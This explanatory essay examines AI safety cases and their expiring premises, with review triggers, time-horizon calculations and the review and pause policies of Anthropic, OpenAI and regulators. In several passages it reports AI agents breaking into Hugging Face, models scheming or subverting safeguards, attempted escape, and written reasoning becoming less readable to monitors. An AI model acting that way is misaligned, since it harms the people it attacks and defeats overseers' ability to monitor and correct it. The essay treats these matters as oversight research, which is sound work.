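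Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the conclusion of a fragment with only seven parts required about 99.3% confidence in every part, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in forecasts about people's future decisions. If one premise ages and confidence in it falls to 80% while the other six parts stay at 99.3%, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 77%. These calculations assume that the parts are independent and must all hold. Separate arguments for the same claim would help, provided that they don't share a premise.

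Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the totals only to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help most. To set those priorities, Barrett and colleagues would rank defeaters by how much they would damage the argument, how likely they are to stand, and how much effort resolving them would take.

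### Dates, triggers and indicators

A fixed deployment window is the simplest protection because it ends whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Clymer and colleagues compare extending a window to renewing a certificate in other industries, which requires a fresh assessment. They call a system acceptable if its chance of causing a catastrophe during the window is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. Four consecutive three-month windows at 0.1% each allow about 0.4% risk over a year, so a regulator that shortens the window also has to lower the threshold to keep the yearly risk constant.

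A time window doesn't help if an assumption fails the week after the review. In that case, Clymer and colleagues rely on continuing audits and immediate revocation, and they single out new jailbreaks as a reason to keep monitoring. Buhl and colleagues want developers to draw up a list of changes in advance, and wider access and further fine-tuning are obvious entries.

Revocation requires somebody to recognise the evidence when it arrives. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case, whereas an ordinary performance target only measures how well the product is doing. Suppose the case claims that a car almost never passes too close to a pedestrian. The company counts close passes per million miles, and if the count exceeds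 the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to deal with it, even if nobody has been hurt.

Buhl and colleagues borrow the idea from Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who led the work on UL 4600. If a safety case gives a success rate for a technique that makes a model refuse harmful requests, they would have the developer track the actual rate after release. Tracking is fairly straightforward for safeguards but harder for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because logs don't show what the model could have done with a better prompt. A developer could instead track the longest task that any customer's agent finishes unaided, or search published work for new scaffolds. Neither indicator would detect an attacker who keeps a good method private.

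In many countries, the operator of a nuclear plant also carries out a periodic safety review, usually every ten years, whether or not anything has triggered one. The operator compares the whole plant with current standards and knowledge, covering ageing, modifications since the last review, and experience at other plants. A plant may have gone through dozens of small changes that were each acceptable when approved, but whose combined effect nobody has examined. Anthropic's "frog-boiling" worry is the same concern applied to models that each improve slightly on the last. A ten-year interval suits a reactor whose design changes slowly, but it would be too long for AI models, because the best models' time horizons have been doubling in a matter of months.

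Regulators can also turn a review trigger into a fixed rule. Clymer and colleagues favour this where possible, and give the example of requiring a company to secure its model's weights once the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are static, while a safety case is supposed to change with the system. Clymer and colleagues partly answer this objection by asking that each rule be published with the argument that motivates it. Regulators can then reopen a rule when its reason no longer holds.

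### One premise written out in full

The following entry is invented, but it uses METR's real time horizon measurement for GPT-5. The danger level of 16 hours is only for illustration, and nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that point.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No model that the company offers, with the tools it supplies, completes half or more of software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. |
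| Where the case uses it | In the argument that the company's agents can't carry out a long intrusion by themselves, and in the argument that a daily human check is frequent enough. |
| Range tested | One agent at a time, on software tasks that a program can mark. Few tasks take people more than eight hours, so the claim about 16 hours is an extrapolation. Nobody has tested groups of agents or customers' own software. |
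| Evidence and date | A 50% time horizon of 214 minutes, August 2025. |
| Margin | A factor of about 4.5, or 2.2 doublings. |
| Review triggers | 1 November 2025, whatever else happens. Before that date: a new model, further training or a new tool; a measured horizon above eight hours; a published scaffold that doubles a model's success on long tasks. |
| Owner | The head of evaluations, who can order a review without the product team's consent. |
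| If it lapses | The company switches off unsupervised agents within a day and keeps the chat service. It restores the agents only when outside reviewers have accepted a different argument, such as one based on monitoring. |

The entry on range is probably the one a hurried developer would leave vague, but it can show readers that the tests never covered groups of agents, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

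The last entry matters because the fallback may rest on the same assumption as the claim. The daily human check also assumes that agents can't do much in a day. If that stops being true, neither the claim nor the check holds, so the company can't rely on the check alone to keep its agents running.

Safety engineers already have a version of this owner. Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Giving that job to someone outside the product team helps guard against the pressure that worried Barrett and colleagues.

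### Working out a lapse date

The date in the specimen comes from a short calculation. Let *H* be the measured time horizon, *L* the danger level, and *D* the time the horizon takes to double. After time *t* the horizon is *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to *L* and solving gives the time left:

*t* = *D* × log₂(*L*/*H*)

Sixteen hours is 960 minutes, about 4.5 times 214 minutes, or 2.2 doublings. How long that takes depends on which estimate of the doubling time the developer uses.

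| Doubling time | Time left from August 2025 | Premise lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (long-run trend since 2019) | about 15 months | November 2026 |
| 4 months (several later estimates) | about 9 months | May 2026 |
| 89 days (METR's estimate for the period since 2024) | about 6 months | February 2026 |

In March 2026, about seven months after GPT-5's release, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. A developer that had used the long-run trend would have scheduled its review for eight months after that evaluation.

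The agreement with the faster rates is weaker than it looks. GPT-5's figure of 214 minutes comes from METR's January 2026 table, and a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If GPT-5's figure fell by the full 20%, the danger level would be 2.5 doublings away, and reaching it would take about 17, 10 and 7 months at the three rates. The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure, so an earlier model might have been closer to the danger level than anyone could tell. METR also published the 89-day estimate in January 2026, using data that included models released after GPT-5, so nobody could have used it in August 2025. The calculation also uses the best model from any company, and a single developer's models may progress faster or slower.

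Even so, the exercise gives some guidance on review intervals. A developer should use the fastest doubling time it considers credible, because an early review takes some staff time but a late one may come after the harm. Half of that doubling time seems a reasonable rule of thumb for the interval, since the developer also needs time to run the tests, argue about them and act. With a doubling time of six months, this gives the three-month interval in the specimen.

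Uncertainty in measuring a model's capabilities can greatly shorten the time before a safety case's assumptions expire. METR's corrected time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. If the danger level were 100 hours and the time horizon doubled every 89 days, the central estimate would leave about nine months, but the upper end would leave less than two. An argument that has to rule out danger should use the upper end.

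A larger margin adds less time than one might expect because the formula contains a logarithm. Raising the danger level from 16 hours to 32 adds one doubling, about three months at the fastest rate. Growth also isn't always smooth. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after several. No doubling time would have predicted that jump, so the specimen has event triggers as well as a date.

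### Readable reasoning as a perishable premise

Some premises have no natural unit such as hours, so a developer can't calculate when they will stop holding. One is that a model's written reasoning shows what it is about to do, so that a person or another model can read it and step in. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues ranked arguments from such externalised reasoning among the three best they examined, judged on practicality, strength and scalability together.

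Researchers recognised that the premise of readable reasoning could expire while they were starting to rely on it. In July 2025 Korbak and about 40 other researchers, several from the leading AI companies, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which describes readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" in its full title. They warned that models' reasoning might become less informative if developers used much more reinforcement learning, trained directly on the reasoning text, or adopted designs that reason without words. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already shown that training on the reasoning text can make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to measure how easily a monitor could use the reasoning and to publish the results.

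In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the premise had weakened.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR's reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's monitoring of its agents all rely on models writing down their intentions, so all three would lose support if models stopped doing so.

The 2025 warning named the likely defeaters, which the 2024 studies of biological risk did not do for the people who later cited them. But calling a premise fragile doesn't establish when to stop relying on it. To set that point, a developer could give a model hidden side tasks, record how often a monitor catches them from the reasoning alone, and decide beforehand what catch rate is too low. Feakins and colleagues suggest an earlier step, in which managers weigh the danger of less readable reasoning before they build an architecture that performs better because of it. At that stage the developer can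 still choose whether the premise lapses.

### Objections

One objection, which is partly right, is that a developer can list only the premises it has noticed, and accidents may come from premises nobody noticed. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about tests, which can't cover a danger nobody thought to look for.

Past cases support listing assumptions more than the objection implies. The Ariane engineers had analysed the variable that caused the failure and decided not to protect it. Goemans and colleagues wrote down most of the doubts about the cyber template two years before those doubts became pressing. In these cases people had noticed the premise and failed to follow it up. For premises nobody has noticed, the best remedy is to give the search to someone who wants to find a flaw. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence lawyer argues one side as strongly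 as possible because somebody else is arguing the other. They would include reviewers from outside the company, since developers building a case for their own system tend to choose tests and interpret results in its favour. Some premises will still be missed, and a wide margin of safety is the only one of these protections that doesn't require knowing what they are.

A harder objection comes from the history of safety cases. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The most probable cause was fuel reaching a hot duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The people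 who prepared the actual safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe after some thirty years of service, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left 40% of the listed hazards open and 30% unclassified.

The safety case method had itself become a reason for false confidence. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has made a similar criticism. According to Clymer and colleagues, she argues that safety cases often omit important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. People asked to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

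Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues adapt this idea by having outside experts write a risk case to set against the developer's safety case, and regulators decide after hearing both. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This is a weak objection to the adapted version, which resembles the search for defeaters that Assurance 2.0 already requires.

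Feakins and colleagues propose building the safety case alongside the system, so that it guides the work instead of being used to approve it afterwards. Review triggers can help with this, because an outsider can easily spot a missed date or a crossed threshold. But a visible problem can still go unaddressed. The Nimrod had reviewers, and anyone could have counted its open hazards. A trigger does little unless somebody outside the project checks whether the developer acted on it.

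In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a less than 20% chance that companies can make such a case for AI systems that outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, if they build those systems within four years. His standard is strict, something like a total existential risk of less than 0.25% over a company's lifetime. The company would need to protect its weights against the best-resourced state attackers and rule out that the model is scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). He expects that existing methods won't provide enough evidence to rule out scheming, even if the model is harmless. He also doesn't expect a company to pause until it can make the case, because a long pause would ruin its competitive position, and he isn't sure that a more responsible company should pause if less careful rivals would carry on.

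Much of this is persuasive for the most capable systems. It is a weaker objection to dated premises, which also help with arguments of modest strength. A developer that can't get the risk below 0.25% can still find out in autumn that its models can do something it relied on them being unable to do in spring. Greenblatt's doubt about pausing is a stronger objection, since a review trigger does little good if the company means to continue regardless. OpenAI's decision to hold back parts of Astra's development shows that a company will sometimes make a sacrifice, but its pause in training lasted two weeks, and Greenblatt has in mind one of many years.

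He also worries that writing safety cases gets researchers into the habit of arguing that a model is safe, and would rather they collected evidence of risk. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect such evidence throughout development. The two sides nearly agree on review triggers. Greenblatt advises readers who disagree with him to write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, so that they don't adjust little by little to each new result.

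## Review dates and triggers in company policies and law

In their first safety policies, in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each named points at which they would test their models again. This resembles Greenblatt's advice to write down in advance what evidence would change one's mind. Some of the companies' triggers have since disappeared, and European and American laws have added others.

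### Compute and months as triggers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms, so a training run counts as twice as large if a new algorithm gets twice as much out of the same hardware. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI chose to test after every twofold increase, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*.

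The companies used compute as a proxy for the capabilities a model gains in training, and elapsed months as a proxy for what people learn to get out of a finished model through fine-tuning, prompting and tools. They couldn't observe either directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares all three companies, notes that their policies typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment.

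The size of the multiple determines how much of a new ability can develop between tests. A model trained with 64 times the effective compute of the last one tested passes six checkpoints under a twofold rule, three under a fourfold rule and two under a sixfold rule. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued from the known case of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged over about a fivefold increase in compute. A fourfold rule puts at least one checkpoint inside that range, so testers could catch the ability partly developed, whereas under a sixfold rule they might see nothing at one test and the whole ability at the next. According to the post, some other change might take only a threefold increase, which Anthropic's fourfold rule could miss.

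These triggers work only if danger grows with training compute or at a steady pace over time. The Project Naptime scaffold made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting software flaws without changing its training compute. Only the time trigger could have led anyone to reassess the model, and Anthropic lengthened that interval from three months to six in October 2024. Version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, no longer has the compute checkpoints, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

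### The rules at the end of 2026

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's models as a whole, including threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. Between reports, Anthropic must describe what has changed whenever it releases a new model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model calls for an update. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

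OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Code of Practice spells out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. When OpenAI accepts the risks of a model, it promises to document why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is close to the list of review triggers that safety engineers recommend. But OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish the conditions, so outsiders may be unable to tell when one has occurred.

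For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI reassesses the risk and updates its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident. Under the framework, OpenAI also treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because testers may have missed some.

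Every six months OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It's easy to read this as a promise to reassess every model twice a year, but it is a promise to consider doing so. OpenAI treats an update as unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
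- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria.

The yearly duties apply to documents and procedures more than to any one model. OpenAI assesses the whole framework at least once every 12 months under both the Californian law and the European Code, and publishes any material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. That review could find that a kind of test no longer works, but nobody would then have to redo the argument for a particular model. Illinois will add annual audits from 2028.

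| Rule | What prompts a new check | Longest interval | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | A new model, or an internal model that needs an update | 3 to 6 months, for the Risk Report | Anthropic |
| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been undermined | 6 months, with three exemptions | OpenAI |
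| California's SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | Changes in law, capabilities or safeguards, and incidents elsewhere in the industry | 12 months, for the framework | OpenAI |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The calendar | 12 months | An auditor |
| OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 | Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, or a problem that may invalidate the safety case | Tied to runs, not dates | OpenAI's research and safety leaders |

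### Six months against the pace of releases

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the leading model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. The leading model can therefore change three or four times in six months, and about seven times in a year. If the best models' time horizons double every four months, they nearly triple between six-monthly reviews.

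This comparison overstates the problem in one respect, because the lead often passes between companies and each company reviews only its own models. But individual companies also release new models quickly. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

thezvi at first objected that three to six months is a long time when a company releases a model every two months. He softened this once he understood that Anthropic also has to publish an update with each new model. He was right to, since the release trigger catches the most obvious way for a premise to lapse. The update compares the new model with the last report, though, so it can miss the "frog-boiling" problem Anthropic described in 2025. The periodic report is the place to catch that, so a long interval still matters.

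OpenAI can skip a six-month update if a more capable model is due within a month. If a company releases a more capable model every two months, a review date that falls at random has about an even chance of qualifying for this exemption. Skipping the update is sensible if the old model is about to leave service. If customers keep using it, though, the six-month check may soon no longer cover it, because the check applies only to OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI must still update after a material change, but this helps only if OpenAI notices the change.

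Shorter intervals wouldn't solve this by themselves. A review every seven weeks would leave little time to run tests like the laboratory trial of novices, whose results took about six months to appear. It would be more workable to run quick tests often and use the results to decide when to run slower ones. OpenAI's framework provides for something like this, with "light touch" evaluations after a model update or when the company has reason to think a model's risks have changed, though OpenAI says only that it "may" conduct them.

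### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A review matters only if it leads to action when a premise no longer holds. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On paper, Anthropic would have had to stop training or deploying such models if its safeguards had fallen behind.

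Version 3 keeps that kind of commitment only when Anthropic is ahead. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety when it leads the field, and to match competitors' measures when those are strong. He thought the most likely situation was a close competitor with weaker safeguards, but he found no rule for it and assumed that Anthropic would carry on. A Risk Report does not block a release, whatever it contains.

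Anthropic's reason is that pausing while others trained and deployed systems without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. He also accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

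He also argued, as thezvi reports, that if a bad finding automatically stops a launch, the people writing the report have a reason to soften it, so a report that can't block anything is more likely to be candid. This seems right, and accident investigators often work on a similar principle, but they usually report to somebody else who can ground the aircraft. Anthropic both receives the report and decides whether to launch.

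The critics focus more on the purpose of a promise than on whether a pause would have been wise. thezvi argued that the earlier safety levels were useful to outsiders because they bound Anthropic to do what it had promised, even after this became expensive, or admit that it hadn't. "If all you have to do is make a self-convincing safety case", he wrote, a company can always do that when the stakes are high enough. He also objected that Anthropic no longer maintains the arrangements that would make a pause possible in practice, which makes it less likely that anyone will seriously consider one.

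The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on how its competitors would behave. If a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead, then the old commitment might have done harm, and Anthropic would have been wrong to keep it. If competitors would have paused too, or if the pledge was putting pressure on them to make their own, as thezvi thinks it was, then dropping it did more harm than Anthropic acknowledges. The new rule also assumes that Anthropic lacks a significant lead. That assumption can expire, and thezvi judged in September 2026 that Anthropic had a clear lead after releasing Claude Opus 5.5.

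Anthropic's commitment at the next threshold is also fairly weak. One of its thresholds is AI research so automated that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate could happen in one year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects, once it reaches that threshold. Anthropic wrote that missing those goals would reflect poorly on it, but described them as "no hard commitments".

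The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk doesn't increase. When the justification for a model already in service fails, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework calls for a new assessment and an updated report, but it doesn't commit the company to withdrawing the model.

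Companies have paused in 2026 even though no rule required it. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incidents. These pauses are far shorter than the one Greenblatt had in mind.

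### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI changed its rules several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to "evolve" the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated and called the original version obsolete, but OpenAI's post uses neither word. Still, by planning to rewrite its main safety policy because of its own forthcoming models, OpenAI is conceding that the policy no longer fits.

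OpenAI also admits in the post that it had not monitored every training and evaluation run in which models used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs because it assumed those were the riskiest workloads, but the July attack came from an evaluation.

OpenAI then tied the scope of monitoring to what models can do. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it began to require monitoring of every use of Astra with tools, in addition to its rule for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol and above. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like the "cannot rule out" rule, this requires caution until staff can show it is unnecessary, but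 over minutes instead of months. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for the training process itself. OpenAI recommended requiring structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that developers could soon make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. A developer following the guidelines would therefore have to write a safety argument, but it might not meet the standard that other industries expect of a safety case.

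卜 describes the procedure in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team writes its safety case. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team has to respond. This step resembles the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

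Two kinds of event can stop a run already under way. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run. Among the company rules described here, this second rule comes closest to a true review trigger, because it concerns the argument itself and leads to a pause rather than a revised document. It still depends on someone recognising that the problem is relevant to the safety case. The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI includes this in their performance reviews.

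OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and they covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of a model, as The Indian Express noted. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi objects that only one level of management holds vetoes, and he would extend them to the board and ordinary technical staff. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at forbidden behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. That would give earlier warning, since a premise such as "the model does not try to escape" fails at the first attempt, even an unsuccessful one.

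On 18 November OpenAI extended the idea to the rest of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, safety depends more on the model behaving well. Reviewers therefore have to ask a different question at each stage and can't simply reuse the earlier answer.

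OpenAI also cited the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security as its grounds for training frontier models without live internet access. Readers can check each of these later and judge whether the rule should still stand. The post is vaguer about who conducts the reviews. OpenAI's decisions "may" go to its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a committee of the board.

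### Who judges that a premise has lapsed

In most of these arrangements, the developer judges its own argument. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Google DeepMind, corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*.

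Anthropic's Risk Reports normally need approval only from its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

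thezvi thinks the company's own judgement is the weak point. Even readers who trust Anthropic to decide whether its argument is strong, he wrote, may not trust every other developer to do the same. He also gave the obvious reply, that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes. The choice isn't only between the developer and a government minister, though, and OpenAI has begun trying a third option.

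On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. A team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. It will examine four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
- Strong tests don't bring out attempts at subversion.
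- Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A case for training Astra's successors would need these premises, and OpenAI says the assessments complement its own safety cases. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report that.

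The outside assessment is an improvement on a company assessing itself, but thezvi points out that it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In September he promised to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators the same access as employees. The four claims will also need checking again once Apollo's four months are over. The outside evaluators can publish a finding that a premise has failed, but nothing in the terms thezvi describes would let them stop a run.

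David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, doubts that more rules are the main remedy. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his essay of 3 October in *The Atlantic*, in which he blamed a culture of sprinting from one launch to the next that leaves too little room for care. He wants the kind of redundancy found in nuclear plants and busy airports, where several systems stand between a human error and a disaster. His criticism applies to all the intervals above, because a company can meet every review date and still review badly if its reviewers have two weeks before the next launch. It also supports triggers that pause the work, since a pause is one of the few rules that give reviewers more time.

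### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI's most ambitious proposal would apply to the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that wanting people to remain in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports the proposal's two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold.

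The idea came from a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on common measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed at each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The measure OpenAI favours, alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th word of a text before seeing it, then over *N* words

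perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A model that gave every word a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. In practice, models predict fragments of words. A developer can calculate the score with little compute at any point in training, and a model can't improve it by cheating on a task, because the measurement doesn't involve one.

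Perplexity has much the same weakness as the compute triggers of 2023, because it mostly reflects what a model learned from predicting text. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning (Infocom). Those techniques produced some of the largest recent gains, including o1-preview's results on Blocksworld. A threshold based on perplexity alone would therefore miss a model that became dangerous through reinforcement learning or better tools. OpenAI published its models' scores over time, which thezvi called an excellent sign, but the figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

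OpenAI proposes basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. This avoids some of the problems with perplexity, since current safety arguments assume that people can monitor models, and a developer can test that assumption directly.

Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would let careful companies take precautions without falling behind, and they cite the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI's own pause in September caused. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its commitment to pause alone. If both companies mean what they say, a binding rule for everyone would remove the reason for the exceptions in their policies.

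The proposal isn't yet such a rule because, as Constantin points out, it doesn't say where the first limit should sit, who would check that companies comply or what would happen to one that didn't. It also leaves the role of governments open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put forward legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development hours earlier, so the two companies were at least asking for common rules on the same day. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. It could draw up the thresholds, but someone other than its founding companies would still need to enforce them.
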